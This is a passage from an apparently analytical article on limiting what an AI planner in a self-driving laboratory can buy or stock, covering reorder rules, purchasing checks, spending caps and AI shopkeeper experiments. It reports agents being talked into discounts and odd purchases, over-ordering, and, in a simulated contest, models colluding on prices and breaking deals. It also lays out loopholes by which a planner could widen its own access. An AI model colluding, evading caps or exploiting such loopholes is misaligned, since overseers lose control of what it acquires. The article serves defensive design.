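Controlling every order does not ensure the second premise, that everything enters the laboratory by the controlled route. Materials can arrive without a purchase order in at least four ways, and purchasing software won't record any of them.

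The Toronto chemists needed a pure sample of their reaction's product to confirm what the agent had identified, so they made one themselves and used it to calibrate the measurements. This is normal practice, but it means the laboratory held a material that would not appear in any order.

A self-driving laboratory can do this on a large scale. If it starts with 200 powders and keeps one new product each week, it has 252 materials after a year, and the number of possible pairs has grown 59%, from 19,900 to 31,626. It might have bought only refills in that time.

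Under this rule, the laboratory discards products after analysis unless a named person decides to keep them. A kept product counts as an addition, so it needs the same sign-off as a purchase before the planner may use it in a design, and it counts towards a separate cap. The rule doesn't cover materials that the robots make and use up on the same day, or the strands that AutoDNA builds from its four nucleotides. These never become stock, so people have to control them by reviewing what the listed materials can produce together, or by checking the designs.

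**Stock shared with other users.** Many laboratories draw on a departmental store or keep their reagents in a room shared by several groups. If the planner reads the whole building's inventory, that stock limits what it can plan, and every group with a budget can widen the limit. The other groups won't know they are doing so. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize what several users share and all depend on, since each shared part can become a path between users.

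To apply this, a laboratory would give the planner its own shelf and record, and treat anything moved there from the common store as a delivery. Transferring a listed material is replenishment and counts towards the yearly total, while transferring anything else is an addition. The rule also has to cover loans, because the robots can use a borrowed bottle as easily as a bought one. This will annoy people who are used to getting solvents from next door, so a laboratory might reasonably exempt a few common materials that are already on the list and have no meaningful cap.

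Samples from collaborators arrive by post or with a visitor. They are free, so no budget holder approves them and there is no purchase order to check them against. Often the label and a covering email are the only description. A second vial from the same collaborator may differ from the first.

A laboratory can close this route by requiring a requisition for free samples, with the price entered as zero. Whoever receives parcels would hold each one until its requisition was approved, and the planner couldn't use the contents before then. A sample with a full specification could be added to the permitted list, and later samples that met the specification would count as refills. A sample with unknown contents would need a new decision each time, as would a kit whose formula the supplier keeps secret.

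Laboratory instruments can provide a second check on materials after the receiving desk. In Liu and colleagues' system, the instrument runs only samples whose position and contents someone has registered, so a vial that bypassed the receiving desk would stay unused until it was registered. But switching on the agent also allowed it to register new plates itself, and a laboratory that relied on registration to control its materials would have to reserve that permission for people. The approved card still fixed which samples the agent could measure within the campaign.

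All three routes require somebody to enter the material in the stock record before the planner can design with it. The stock record is therefore a better place for a general rule than the purchasing office. Bought, made, borrowed and donated materials all go through the same check if the record accepts a new entry only with an approval number and the person who makes the entry is not the person who gave the approval. In GAO's terms this is a preventive control, which managers should consider first. A regular shelf count is a detective control and would catch a bottle that someone loaded under another bottle's name. The count works only if somebody acts on it before the robots use the material. In a laboratory of two or three people, where the same person approves and unpacks, a count by someone from another group may be the most practical alternative.

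A laboratory can pay another organisation to make a material or run an experiment, either directly or through a marketplace such as Scientist.com. If the contractor sends back a material, the laboratory can handle it like any other delivery. If the contractor sends back only data, the laboratory's stock doesn't change, so neither the stock record nor a count will show that the planner has run an experiment with materials the laboratory doesn't hold.

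Purchasing rules may miss work sent to outside laboratories because service contracts are usually in a different category from chemicals, often with a different approver. A planner that can send designs to an outside laboratory gains access to that laboratory's materials, however carefully its own laboratory's stock is managed. Judging each service contract by the materials it uses would close this route. Each request for outside work would name its materials. Listed materials would count towards their caps, and unlisted ones would need the same sign-off as an addition to the list. The planner also must not have its own account with a contractor. The laboratory can't inspect the contractor's stock, so it would depend on the contractor to use only the materials named in the request.

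## Automatic replenishment and links to suppliers

People hand restocking to software more readily than any other part of purchasing, because someone has already approved the material and they don't want a week-long run to stop when a bottle runs out over the weekend. These orders fall under the third premise, that replenishment brings in only listed materials, in permitted amounts. Software that reorders whenever stock runs low can violate either condition without anyone adding a material to the list.

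### When to reorder

The simplest automatic system compares the stock with a fixed level, the reorder point, and places an order when the stock falls that far. Microsoft's *Reorder Point Field, Item Table*, part of the documentation for its business software, suggests setting the level at the expected use during the lead time. A laboratory that uses 20 mL of a reagent a day and waits four days for delivery would then reorder at 80 mL. But use is above average about half the time, so the shelf would run dry before about half of all deliveries. The usual formula adds a safety margin:

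$$\text{reorder point} = dL + z\,\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

Here $d$ is average daily use, $L$ is the lead time in days, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of daily use, and $z$ sets how much risk of running out the laboratory accepts. If $\sigma$ is 6 mL and $z$ is 1.645, the reorder point is 80 + 1.645 × 6 × 2, or about 100 mL. With that value of $z$, the stock lasts until the delivery 95% of the time, provided daily use follows a bell curve and each day's use is independent of the last.

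Suppose each order brings 400 mL and the shelf limit is 500 mL. An order placed when 100 mL remains just passes the shelf check, because it would bring the stock to exactly 500 mL. Over a year, the laboratory uses 7.3 litres, places about 18 orders, and runs short about once.

A planner's use of materials may not be independent from day to day, because it can run the same high-use recipe all week. If daily use were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation over four days would be 24 mL instead of 12, and the reorder point would rise to about 120 mL. The formula also treats the lead time as fixed. Lead time includes any wait for approval, so slow approval raises the reorder point.

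### The planner's use sets the flow

The formula does not limit how much arrives in a year. If the planner starts designing experiments that use 40 mL a day, the same rule triggers 36 or 37 orders a year instead of 18, and 14.6 litres arrive. The planner has then doubled the laboratory's purchases through its choice of recipes, without anyone editing a setting, even though each order is for a listed material and keeps the shelf within its limit.

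The planner may have a good scientific reason, as AutoDNA's agents did when they strengthened their DNA synthesis recipe.

The rule does limit how much can be bought. It counts material on order as stock, so in this example it won't place a second order until the first has arrived. It can buy at most 400 mL every four days, or 36.5 litres a year, which is five times the amount people intended when they set it up. With next-day delivery, the maximum would be 146 litres a year. A faster supplier therefore raises the limit on flow, even though the list, the shelf limit and the reorder rule stay the same.

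If people set only a shelf limit, the third premise remains true throughout, as with the weekly refills of a 500 mL shelf. The result is a larger bill when the material is washing buffer, but if people meant to limit the total amount of a material, they have left that total for the planner to decide.

Some software adjusts the reorder point to recent use. If daily use doubles to 40 mL and the standard deviation also doubles, the formula gives a reorder point of about 200 mL. An order of 400 mL at that point would bring the shelf to 600 mL if the robots used nothing more before it arrived. The software has to order less each time, or it will also exceed the shelf limit.

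### Reorder settings at a cloud laboratory

Emerald Cloud Lab is a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Its documentation is the closest thing to direct evidence of how automatic replenishment works in a heavily automated laboratory. The documentation describes what the software can do but not how customers use it, and several pages date from September 2022, so the current software may differ.

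Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Inventory]* describes the record behind each automatic reorder. When the current amount of a material plus the amount on order falls below a threshold, the software orders a set quantity. The current amount excludes anything that a confirmed or running experiment has requested.

Reserving stock when the planner confirms an experiment stops two experiments from relying on the same bottle, but it also lets plans trigger orders before the robots use anything. Suppose the shelf holds 300 mL of a reagent, the reorder threshold is 100 mL and the reorder quantity is 400 mL. The planner confirms a batch of experiments that needs 250 mL, the unreserved amount drops to 50 mL, and an order goes out. If the planner then cancels the experiments, the delivery brings the shelf to 700 mL, which would exceed a 500 mL storage limit.

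Giving the planner read-only access to the stock record does not prevent this, because the planner never has to edit the record. The shelf check has to count everything in the building, including reserved material. It would then reject the order, because 300 + 400 exceeds 500. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Sample Shipments* lists a function for cancelling outstanding orders, which would also solve the problem if somebody noticed in time.

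Microsoft's software also works from projected stock, but it creates an order proposal. A laboratory could have a person review the proposal before it becomes an order.

Emerald's reorder record has no field for a monthly or yearly cap, so a customer who wanted one would have to enforce it elsewhere. Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadInventory*, which documents the function for creating and editing these records, describes measuring stock either by total amount or by the number of unopened containers. Under the second method, a shelf full of half-used bottles counts as empty, so reordering can also push the shelf past its limit.

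If a user of the same function leaves the threshold blank, the software sets it to zero. Recorded amounts can't be negative, so a rule with that setting would presumably never place an order.

Replacing expired stock adds to the yearly total, on top of what experiments use. Emerald's records can give a material a shelf life, after which the laboratory should discard it. A rule can also refill a prepared solution by having the laboratory make more of it. This uses up ingredients that may have their own reorder rules, so making one solution can trigger several orders.

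According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *SyncOrders*, the company can fill an order from its own stock without a physical delivery, by transferring ownership of the samples in its database. This largely removes the four-day wait that limited the flow in the earlier example. A customer who wants to maintain a limit on inventory in a cloud laboratory therefore has to count each change of ownership as a delivery under the caps.

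Emerald's records would at least let a person trace what happened. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Transaction, Order]* includes a flag for automatic orders and a list of the experiments waiting for each one. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *OrderSamples*, automatic orders have no named creator, but the reorder record lists its author and every order it has generated. Someone who read that history once a month would see the flow of orders rising.

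### From a supplier's catalogue to a purchase order

Once a rule or a person decides to buy something, many organisations send the order to the supplier in cXML, a standard format for exchanging purchasing documents between companies' computers. Its "PunchOut" procedure lets a buyer shop on a supplier's website from inside the buyer's own purchasing software. SAP's *cXML Reference Guide* (2025) lists chemicals and reagents as one example of what suppliers sell this way. It also estimates that a buyer can set up and test a connection to a PunchOut-ready supplier in less than a day, so a laboratory that has always bought by hand could quickly connect its planner to a catalogue.

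The process starts when a user opens a requisition and selects a supplier. The purchasing software sends the supplier a request that identifies the buyer, usually through an intermediary that verifies it. The supplier replies with a web address, which opens in the user's browser with the user already logged in. When the user fills a basket and checks out, the supplier's website sends the basket back to the purchasing software, where its contents become lines in the requisition. The supplier has quoted a price but hasn't yet received an order.

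The software then applies the buyer's approval rules. After approval, it turns the requisition into a purchase order and sends it to the supplier, who books the order by acknowledging it. Coupa's *Punchout Ordering* describes the same sequence in Coupa's purchasing software.

The approval rules determine whether a person sees a purchase request. According to SAP, if an item needs no approval, the purchase order goes directly to the supplier. If a laboratory exempts refills from approval, which orders skip human review therefore depends on how its software recognises a refill.

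A laboratory can check purchases against its permitted list at several points:

| Where the check runs | What it can do | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's catalogue | Show only listed products | Purchases from other suppliers, and items typed in by hand |
| Returned basket | Reject unlisted products before anyone reads the request | Changes made to the requisition afterwards |
| Approval rules | Send unlisted products to a named person | Anything the rules exempt |
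| Purchase order, just before it goes out | Compare the final products and quantities with the list and caps | A supplier's mistake or substitution in the parcel |
| Receiving desk | Compare the parcel with the order | A changed formula under the same label |

Restricting the catalogue is the weakest of these. SAP notes that a supplier could build a separate web store for each of a customer's cost centres, so a laboratory might ask for one that contains only its listed materials, but other stores would remain open. According to UC San Diego's *Lab Supply Punchouts*, researchers can still get products blocked in one supplier's PunchOut through another. The university arranged this to save money and reduce deliveries, not to keep materials out, but it shows that blocking a product in one catalogue does little to prevent its purchase.

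Some systems also let users bypass the catalogue. Rutgers University's *Labviva Free Text and Quote Ordering System* (2022) says staff can order products missing from the catalogue by describing them or attaching a supplier's quote. A planner's account should not have this option, though it is useful for scientists.

The best place for the main check is just before the purchase order goes out, because every order sent through the software passes that point. Checking the returned basket is less reliable because SAP's procedure lets users, including approvers, reopen it on the supplier's website and change it, so the laboratory would have to repeat the check after each change.

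These checks can apply special rules to the planner only if the software can identify which requests come from it. A PunchOut request can include the user's name, email address and cost centre. If the planner uses a scientist's login, the purchasing software will apply the scientist's permissions.

### What to match

Checking an order against a list requires data that can be matched to the list's entries. SAP's standard requires each item in a returned basket to have the supplier's part number, price, description, unit of measure and category code, but not its chemical identity. Buyers and suppliers can agree to exchange extra data, which could include a registry number for the substance, but each pair has to arrange this themselves.

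A list of catalogue numbers is the strictest kind, since software can accept exact matches and refuse everything else. But the main number may not be enough to identify a product. SAP gives the example of a supplier that uses the same part number for a single item and a box, and tells them apart with an auxiliary number. A check that ignored the auxiliary number could approve a box when only the single item was allowed.

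The auxiliary number can also contain the details of a custom product, in a form that "makes sense only to the supplier". Every compound made to order could then have the same part number, and the buyer's software could not tell them apart. A person therefore needs to decide on each custom purchase, unless the supplier agrees to send a description that software can check.

Even an exact match can bring the wrong amount if the laboratory and the supplier count units differently. Hammer and Premnath (2026), two executives at the purchasing-software company Labviva, complain in *The Metabolism of Science* that distributors can't agree on what makes a pack or a case. They claim that software can now convert these units with 99.7% precision. If so, about three conversions in a thousand are still wrong, and a laboratory that reorders hundreds of materials would probably encounter some of these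 errors. Checking the delivered amount in grams or millilitres at the receiving desk would catch them before the material reached the robots.

Matching by chemical identity lets the laboratory buy a listed substance from a new supplier without changing the list. But a match doesn't confirm purity or concentration, so this method works better as a second check that a catalogue number refers to the expected substance.

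Emerald's system stores supplier details separately from the definition of the material. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Product]* describes a record for each item on sale, with its supplier and catalogue number. The record links the item to a "model", which defines what the material is once it reaches the laboratory. Several products can supply one model, and the reorder function rejects a rule if the product doesn't supply the stated model.

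This protects the laboratory only if the link is right. Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadProduct* documents a function that creates a product record from a page on certain suppliers' websites or from details the user types in. If a planner could use it to link a new product to an existing model, a later refill could bring in something different under that model's name. A scientist could do the same by accident. When a product is not for sale, the ordering function's error message suggests looking for another product or creating a new listing. A laboratory that matches on models should therefore treat each new product link as an addition to the permitted list.

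Category codes are too broad for a permitted list. SAP says that purchasing systems use them for accounting and reports, and one category can contain many different products. If a laboratory exempts a category of reagents from approval, the planner can buy anything the supplier has put in that category. Categories are better for deciding who should read a request, for example by sending every request for chemicals to the safety officer.

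SAP's standard also allows purchases with nothing reliable to match, such as items described in free text and materials without a material number. A blanket order can cover unplanned materials up to a total value, but that limit doesn't control which materials are bought or in what quantity. The planner's account should not be able to use any of these options.

### What companies are selling

Labviva sells purchasing software to life-science laboratories. In R&D World's *New offering from Labviva streamlines research procurement workflows* (2024), its chief technology officer, Nicholas Rioux, claimed that the company's inventory system automatically replenishes customers' stock. He also described an "AI ordering agent" that learns from shortages and delivery times which supplier to use and when to buy. The system monitors how often laboratories use each product to learn which locations need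 restocking. GEN's *AI Inventory Management System*, a short product notice, repeats Labviva's claim that its recommendations cover 15 million products.

These features are convenient, and they relate to both parts of the third premise. An agent that switches suppliers during a shortage may also switch products, and a system that learns stock levels from use will learn them from the planner's decisions.

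Labviva (2026) announced a set of six specialised AI agents in June 2026, coordinated by a language model. One of them, the Inventory Agent, is meant to trigger replenishment without waiting for a request, but according to a footnote the feature is in development and "Not available for commercial purchase". This seems inconsistent with Rioux's claim two years earlier. The older system may use ordinary reorder rules that the new agent is intended to replace, but Labviva doesn't explain the difference in its announcement. The company also claims that a Compliance Agent checks every transaction against internal and safety requirements before it goes through. A permitted list could be one of those requirements if the customer supplied it.

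Hammer and Premnath eventually want software to identify the materials for an experiment as a researcher designs it in an electronic notebook, check the institution's stock and order whatever is missing, "without human intervention". The checks they mention at the ordering step are for grant rules and preferred prices. If an AI planner wrote the design, it would in effect have purchasing authority over anything it could put in a procedure, including materials the laboratory had never held.

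They also call for human approval above set thresholds, and for "blast radius" controls that limit the scope of any single action. Such a limit would stop one enormous order, but not the 91 ordinary orders through which the 400 mL rule reaches 36.5 litres in a year.

Scientist.com, the marketplace for outside laboratory work, announced a more direct link in October 2026. The company claims its AI agents can read an experimental protocol, find laboratories that can carry it out, compare their proposals and turn the chosen one into an order. Outside assistants such as Claude can search for suppliers and start a purchase through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Scientist.com says its agents keep to each customer's approved suppliers and spending limits, and that customers can keep people in charge of choosing suppliers and committing money,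 but customers have to choose that arrangement. The important setting for a planner with this connection is whether it can complete a request or only start one.

The company is also linking purchases to stock records. *Scientist.com Expands R&D Platform Capabilities with SciSure’s Integrated LabOps Inventory and Compliance* (2026) announced a partnership with SciSure, whose software manages inventories and safety checks. A shared record could help a laboratory enforce its caps, because the purchasing system would show what was in stock. It could also make it easier to report shortages directly to suppliers.

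These are all vendors' accounts of their own products. They show that companies want to sell a link between experimental design and purchasing, but not that any self-driving laboratory's planner orders its own materials.

### Keeping refills within bounds

The most direct way to control the flow of materials is to cap how much of each can arrive in a period. If the laboratory expects to use 20 mL of a reagent a day, or 7.3 litres a year, a yearly cap of 8 litres leaves a little room. The replenishment rule can then place 20 orders of 400 mL, and software refuses the next one until a person raises the cap.

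A yearly cap doesn't control timing. At one order every four days, the planner could bring in the whole 8 litres within 80 days and leave the laboratory without the reagent for the rest of the year. A monthly cap of 800 mL would slow this down, but if it applied to calendar months, the rule could trigger two orders at the end of one month and two at the start of the next, for a total of 1.6 litres in 12 days. Applying the cap to any 30 consecutive days avoids this problem, but it will also block orders for some legitimate bursts of work.

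The cap has to apply to the total amount of the material, across all the products that supply it. If the list allows 8 litres each of two interchangeable products, the laboratory can receive 16 litres.

Treating substitutes as additions, unless they are already on the list, preserves the limit on the kinds of material that can be ordered. Runs may stall during a shortage, so it makes sense to approve alternatives in advance for the materials the laboratory uses most. The rule can't prevent a supplier from shipping a different product, so the receiving desk has to check for that. It also doesn't guard against a new formula sold under the old product number.

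The planner also shouldn't be able to edit the reorder rule. Ordinary software can enforce this. Lightspeed's *2026-04 Reorder Points Support* (2026), an update to a retail system, lets other programs set reorder points only if they have permission to write to the inventory, and they can then change up to 1,000 in a single request. Judging by its name, "inventory:write", this permission probably covers other inventory changes too. A laboratory that gave its planner a similar permission to correct stock counts might unknowingly let it change reorder points as well.

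Locking the reorder rule stops the planner from editing it, but the planner can still trigger orders by using up stock, so the rule also needs a cap on orders. The lock must also prevent automatic changes. If software recalculates the reorder point from recent use, the planner can change it just by using more, even without permission to edit it. The software can suggest a new reorder point, but a person should enter it.

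A fixed reorder point goes out of date when the work changes. If use rises from 20 to 30 mL a day and varies as much as before, the laboratory needs an average of 120 mL while it waits for a delivery, but it still reorders at 100 mL. It then runs out before about 95% of deliveries. These shortages are a nuisance, but they alert staff to the change. Whoever raises the reorder point should first find out why the planner is using 50% more.

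## Spending limits

Most organisations already limit purchases with budgets. A laboratory could give its planner a budget instead of writing specifications and yearly caps for 200 powders, but a budget doesn't limit which materials the planner chooses.

### Four kinds of cap

| Cap | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per order | No order above $500 | How many orders go out |
| Per period | No more than $5,000 a month | How the planner divides the money |
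| Per supplier | No more than $1,000 a month with any one supplier | The same material from another supplier |
| Per category | No more than $2,000 a month on chemicals | Every product in the category |

Organisations usually combine these. A cap per order stops one large mistake, and a cap per period stops a long run of small ones.

A spending cap of zero blocks all purchases from a supplier or category, so setting it for every supplier except two has the same effect as a list of two permitted suppliers. Any higher cap lets the planner choose freely, within that amount, among whatever the supplier or category offers.

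The simplest way to enforce a cap is an approval threshold. Purchasing software passes orders below a certain value and sends larger ones to a person. With a threshold of $500, someone has to approve an order for $900, but two orders for $450 each go through without review. An ordinary reorder rule can split a purchase this way even if the planner isn't trying to evade the limit. To catch split purchases, the software has to add up recent orders for the same material and compare the total with the threshold.

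People have long made small purchases with light supervision. A 2017 GAO review of small purchases on US government cards found little evidence of potential fraud but did find problems with documentation. Poor paperwork on a $40 purchase can't do much financial harm, but it is more serious when the purchase is laboratory stock, because without a record nobody can tell later who approved the material or why.

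With a restricted payment card, the card issuer enforces the spending limits instead of the laboratory. The issuer declines any payment that exceeds a set amount or would take the month's spending over a set total, and it can block whole types of merchant. The planner can't change these settings unless somebody gives it access to the card account. But blocking by merchant type can't distinguish between products from the same seller, and a scientific supplier may sell both pipette tips and thousands of chemicals.

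The software also has to count each purchase order toward the cap when the order goes out. If it counts the money only when the laboratory pays the invoice, and suppliers allow 30 days to pay, the planner can place a month of orders before the total rises.

### Signed mandates for AI agents

Payment systems are generally designed for a person clicking "buy". If software clicks it instead, the seller can't easily tell whether anyone authorised the purchase. Google and more than 60 partners started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to address this. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. The recipient of a mandate can use the signature to check who authorised it and whether anyone has changed it since.

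*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the official AP2 specification, describes two linked mandates. A Checkout Mandate secures what is being bought, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the buyer or seller can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. According to Davies Meyer's *AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol)*, a marketing agency's glossary entry that predates the current specification, a mandate can limit the amount, validity period, merchant types and number of transactions.

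A mandate for $5,000 a month at scientific suppliers is a spending limit in the usual sense. The laboratory's signature proves that the planner had permission to spend the money, but the planner still chooses the materials. The Checkout Mandate is more useful because it identifies the goods. A laboratory could have a separate program that signs one only if every product in the basket is on the permitted list. The list would then determine what the planner could buy, and the seller would receive the approval in a form that the planner couldn't alter.

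A mandate doesn't confirm that the right goods have arrived either, so a laboratory would still need its receiving desk to check deliveries. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a draft proposal for connecting AP2 to a system for verifying deliveries, describes AP2 as an authorisation and security layer and leaves delivery checks, escrow and settlement to other systems.

Google's AP2 protocol passed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. Lumar, a company that assesses how ready websites are for AI agents, found early pilots of AP2 but no verified production use by outside companies as of 28 July 2026. Laboratories that buy by purchase order and invoice have little need for AP2 yet. It would matter more to a laboratory whose planner bought directly from suppliers' websites.

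### What $5,000 a month allows

Suppose a laboratory gives its planner $5,000 a month and caps each order at $500. Over a year, the planner can place 120 orders at the cap or 1,200 orders at $50, and neither limit specifies what it may buy.

At its fastest, the reorder rule places 91 orders a year for the reagent that arrives in 400 mL refills, bringing in five times the intended amount. If each refill costs $50, the year's orders total $4,550. That is less than the planner's allowance for one month, so the orders never trigger either spending limit.

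The effect on the number of different materials is larger. If the planner spends one month's money on a hundred different powders at $50 each, a tenth of the permitted order size, a laboratory that began with 200 powders ends the month with 300, and the number of possible pairs rises from 19,900 to 44,850. If the planner did the same every month for a year, the laboratory would have 1,400 powders and 979,300 possible pairs, about 49 times as many pairs as it started with.

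A budget does put some limit on amounts. If the planner has $B$ to spend and the lowest price it can find for a material is $p$ per litre, it can buy at most

$$\frac{B}{p}$$

litres. At $50 for 400 mL, the reagent costs $125 a litre, so a cap of $1,000 a year on that one reagent allows 8 litres, the same as the yearly cap suggested for it earlier. But if a supplier starts selling larger bottles at $50 a litre, $1,000 buys 20 litres. A cap in litres would not have moved.

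To limit quantities through spending, people have to set a separate budget for each material and revise it whenever the price changes. This requires a list of permitted materials, and once people have that list, they might as well set the caps in litres.

Price is also a poor guide to which purchases deserve attention. It depends on a chemical's production volume, purity, pack size and number of competing suppliers. Some toxic and corrosive chemicals are cheap because industry uses them by the tonne, while a harmless research compound can cost hundreds of dollars for a few milligrams because few people buy it. US reporting thresholds for hazardous chemicals are sensibly set in pounds, because a dollar threshold would catch a small bottle of the research compound and miss a drum of the industrial chemical.

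A material's price doesn't indicate how many experiments it makes possible. A new powder adds the same number of possible pairings with other materials whether it costs $20 or $400. Free samples and products that the laboratory keeps cost nothing, so spending limits don't apply to them.

### AI shopkeepers with real money

The best-documented AI systems with a budget run shops. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, set up one such shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and its staff filled the shop's fridge.

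Claudius started with a sum of money and was told in its prompt that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was also told there that the store held about 30 of each product and that it shouldn't order far more than that. Anthropic describes no software that enforced this stock limit.

Claudius tracked its stock and reordered items when they ran low, but it was much worse at deciding what was worth buying. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others joined in, and Claudius bought many metal cubes. It quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave a discount code to almost anyone who argued for one.

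The balance limited losses but did not prevent unsuitable purchases, and Claudius began stocking metal cubes in an office snack shop after a customer's joke. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items, but those refusals came from the model's own judgement and would have been the same with a much larger balance. A laboratory that hoped for similar judgement from its planner would be relying on the planner to police itself, which separate purchasing is meant to avoid.

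Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports the results of several changes to the AI shopkeeper. Anthropic moved it to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, let it see what it had paid for each item, and gave it a web browser for comparing suppliers. Anthropic deliberately withheld a payment interface so that the shopkeeper always had to check with a person before buying.

Anthropic also required Claudius to use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before quoting them for new product requests. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, though it is unclear how much the procedure contributed, because the models and tools improved over the same period. Claudius did not have to check whether the shop should sell the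 item at all.

A second agent was a less effective check. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. It rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many as it rejected. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Letting one language-model agent approve another's requisitions carries the same risk.

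The clearest case against relying on a spending cap was a proposed contract for onions. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery in January. Both agents liked the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. They dropped it after another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans this kind of contract. A $500 order cap would have let the deal through, because recognizing the problem required knowledge of the law.

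Anthropic later lent the system to Wall Street Journal reporters, who set out to break it. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was ruined financially. The small balance limited the damage, but almost any spending limit would have allowed the fish, even though it was clearly an unplanned addition to a vending machine's stock.

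### Larger budgets in 2026

Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that its only requirements were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit.

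Luna stocked the shop with books, games, art prints and candles. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, mentions that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and puts the shop's early loss at about $13,000. In June, Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) listed repeated over-ordering of candles among the shop's problems. The shop was still losing money fast in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to an SFGate report.

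An overall budget is a weak control on this sort of mistake, because $100,000 can buy a large number of candles. A limit of 30 per product would have stopped a large order of one kind but not an order for too many kinds. A list of permitted products would have prevented the latter.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more favorable account of the café's first two weeks, but that is too short a time to judge Mona's purchasing.

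Andon Labs compares models with a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. Each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The current version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that models start with $500 and that Claude Opus 5 led the table in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87. That is about 18% of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make.

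In a separate contest, the Arena, several models run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed gives the July results as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead says Opus 5 won with $11,182, but that figure matches the model's average from the solo test, so the article probably confuses the two. It also reports that the models began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

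Vending-Bench requires agents to negotiate with suppliers, though it doesn't test whether they stay within a spending limit. An agent that negotiates better pays less per litre, so the same budget buys more material. A spending limit therefore restricts a planner less as the planner gets better at negotiating. The Arena raises a practical concern for laboratories that run several agents with separate budgets. If the agents can order for one another, the effective cap is the sum of their budgets.

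The shops' losses are a poor guide to what a laboratory would lose, because Claudius lost much of its money to customers who enjoyed tricking it, and nobody haggles with a planner over discounts. But bad purchases are easier to notice in a shop, where the item sits unsold and the accounts show a loss within weeks. A laboratory has no such signal, since an unsuitable material may cost very little and work perfectly. A laboratory's stock can also build up, because there are no customers to buy it.

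The shops are better evidence about controls than about losses. In each shop, a budget limited how much an agent could lose but had little influence on what it bought. Because a budget restricts only the amount spent, there is no reason to expect a different result in a laboratory.

### Pricing an experiment

A planner with a budget has to know what its experiments will cost. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tests this ability on 1,427 chemical reactions, using a fixed database of 230,775 supplier quotes for 2,261 chemicals. Each chemical has about 102 quotes on average, for different packs, purities and suppliers, so a chemical rarely has a single price.

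The agent receives a description of a very small reaction, which uses 1 millimole of the ingredient that runs out first. It has to identify each chemical, look up quotes, calculate the mass it needs, choose a pack and add up the costs. It must buy the smallest pack that is big enough and at least 95% pure. For example, 1.5 millimoles of a chemical that weighs 200 grams per mole is 1.5 × 200 × 0.001, or 0.3 grams. If the smallest pack on sale is 1 gram, the laboratory pays for the whole gram and keeps 0.7 grams as stock, which the planner can use for something else.

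The best agent, which used Qwen3.5-Plus, came within 25% of the correct cost for 50.6% of reactions, compared with 38.3% for GPT-5 and 34.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three trained chemists, who divided the reactions among themselves and used the same database, did so for 66.9%. Newer models may do better, but the chemists' score suggests that estimating these costs is hard for people too, including anyone asked to check a planner's estimate.

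Scanning errors and free-form text in the descriptions lowered accuracy within 10% from 34.6% to 18.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, and from 57.0% to 46.7% for the chemists. Accuracy within 25% also fell for longer syntheses, from 42% for single-step reactions to 16% for three-step routes.

The agents failed at different steps. When Qwen3.5-Plus had found the right quotes, it chose a suitable pack only 18.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fairly good at choosing packs but rarely added up the total correctly. Some failures were missing answers. In purchasing, these are better than wrong answers because a person can fill a gap more easily than notice a wrong number.

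These errors cause waste but don't break a spending limit, provided the software checks the supplier's actual price rather than the planner's estimate. Suppose the planner estimates that an experiment's five reagents will cost $400 in total, but they actually cost $600 and only $500 of the month's budget is left. The planner may buy four and then be unable to afford the fifth. The experiment can't run, and the laboratory may have no other use for the four reagents. To prevent this, the software should price the whole design from current quotes before the first order goes out. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* leaves out shipping, stock availability and bulk discounts, all of which would make real estimates harder.

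### Stopping a runaway process

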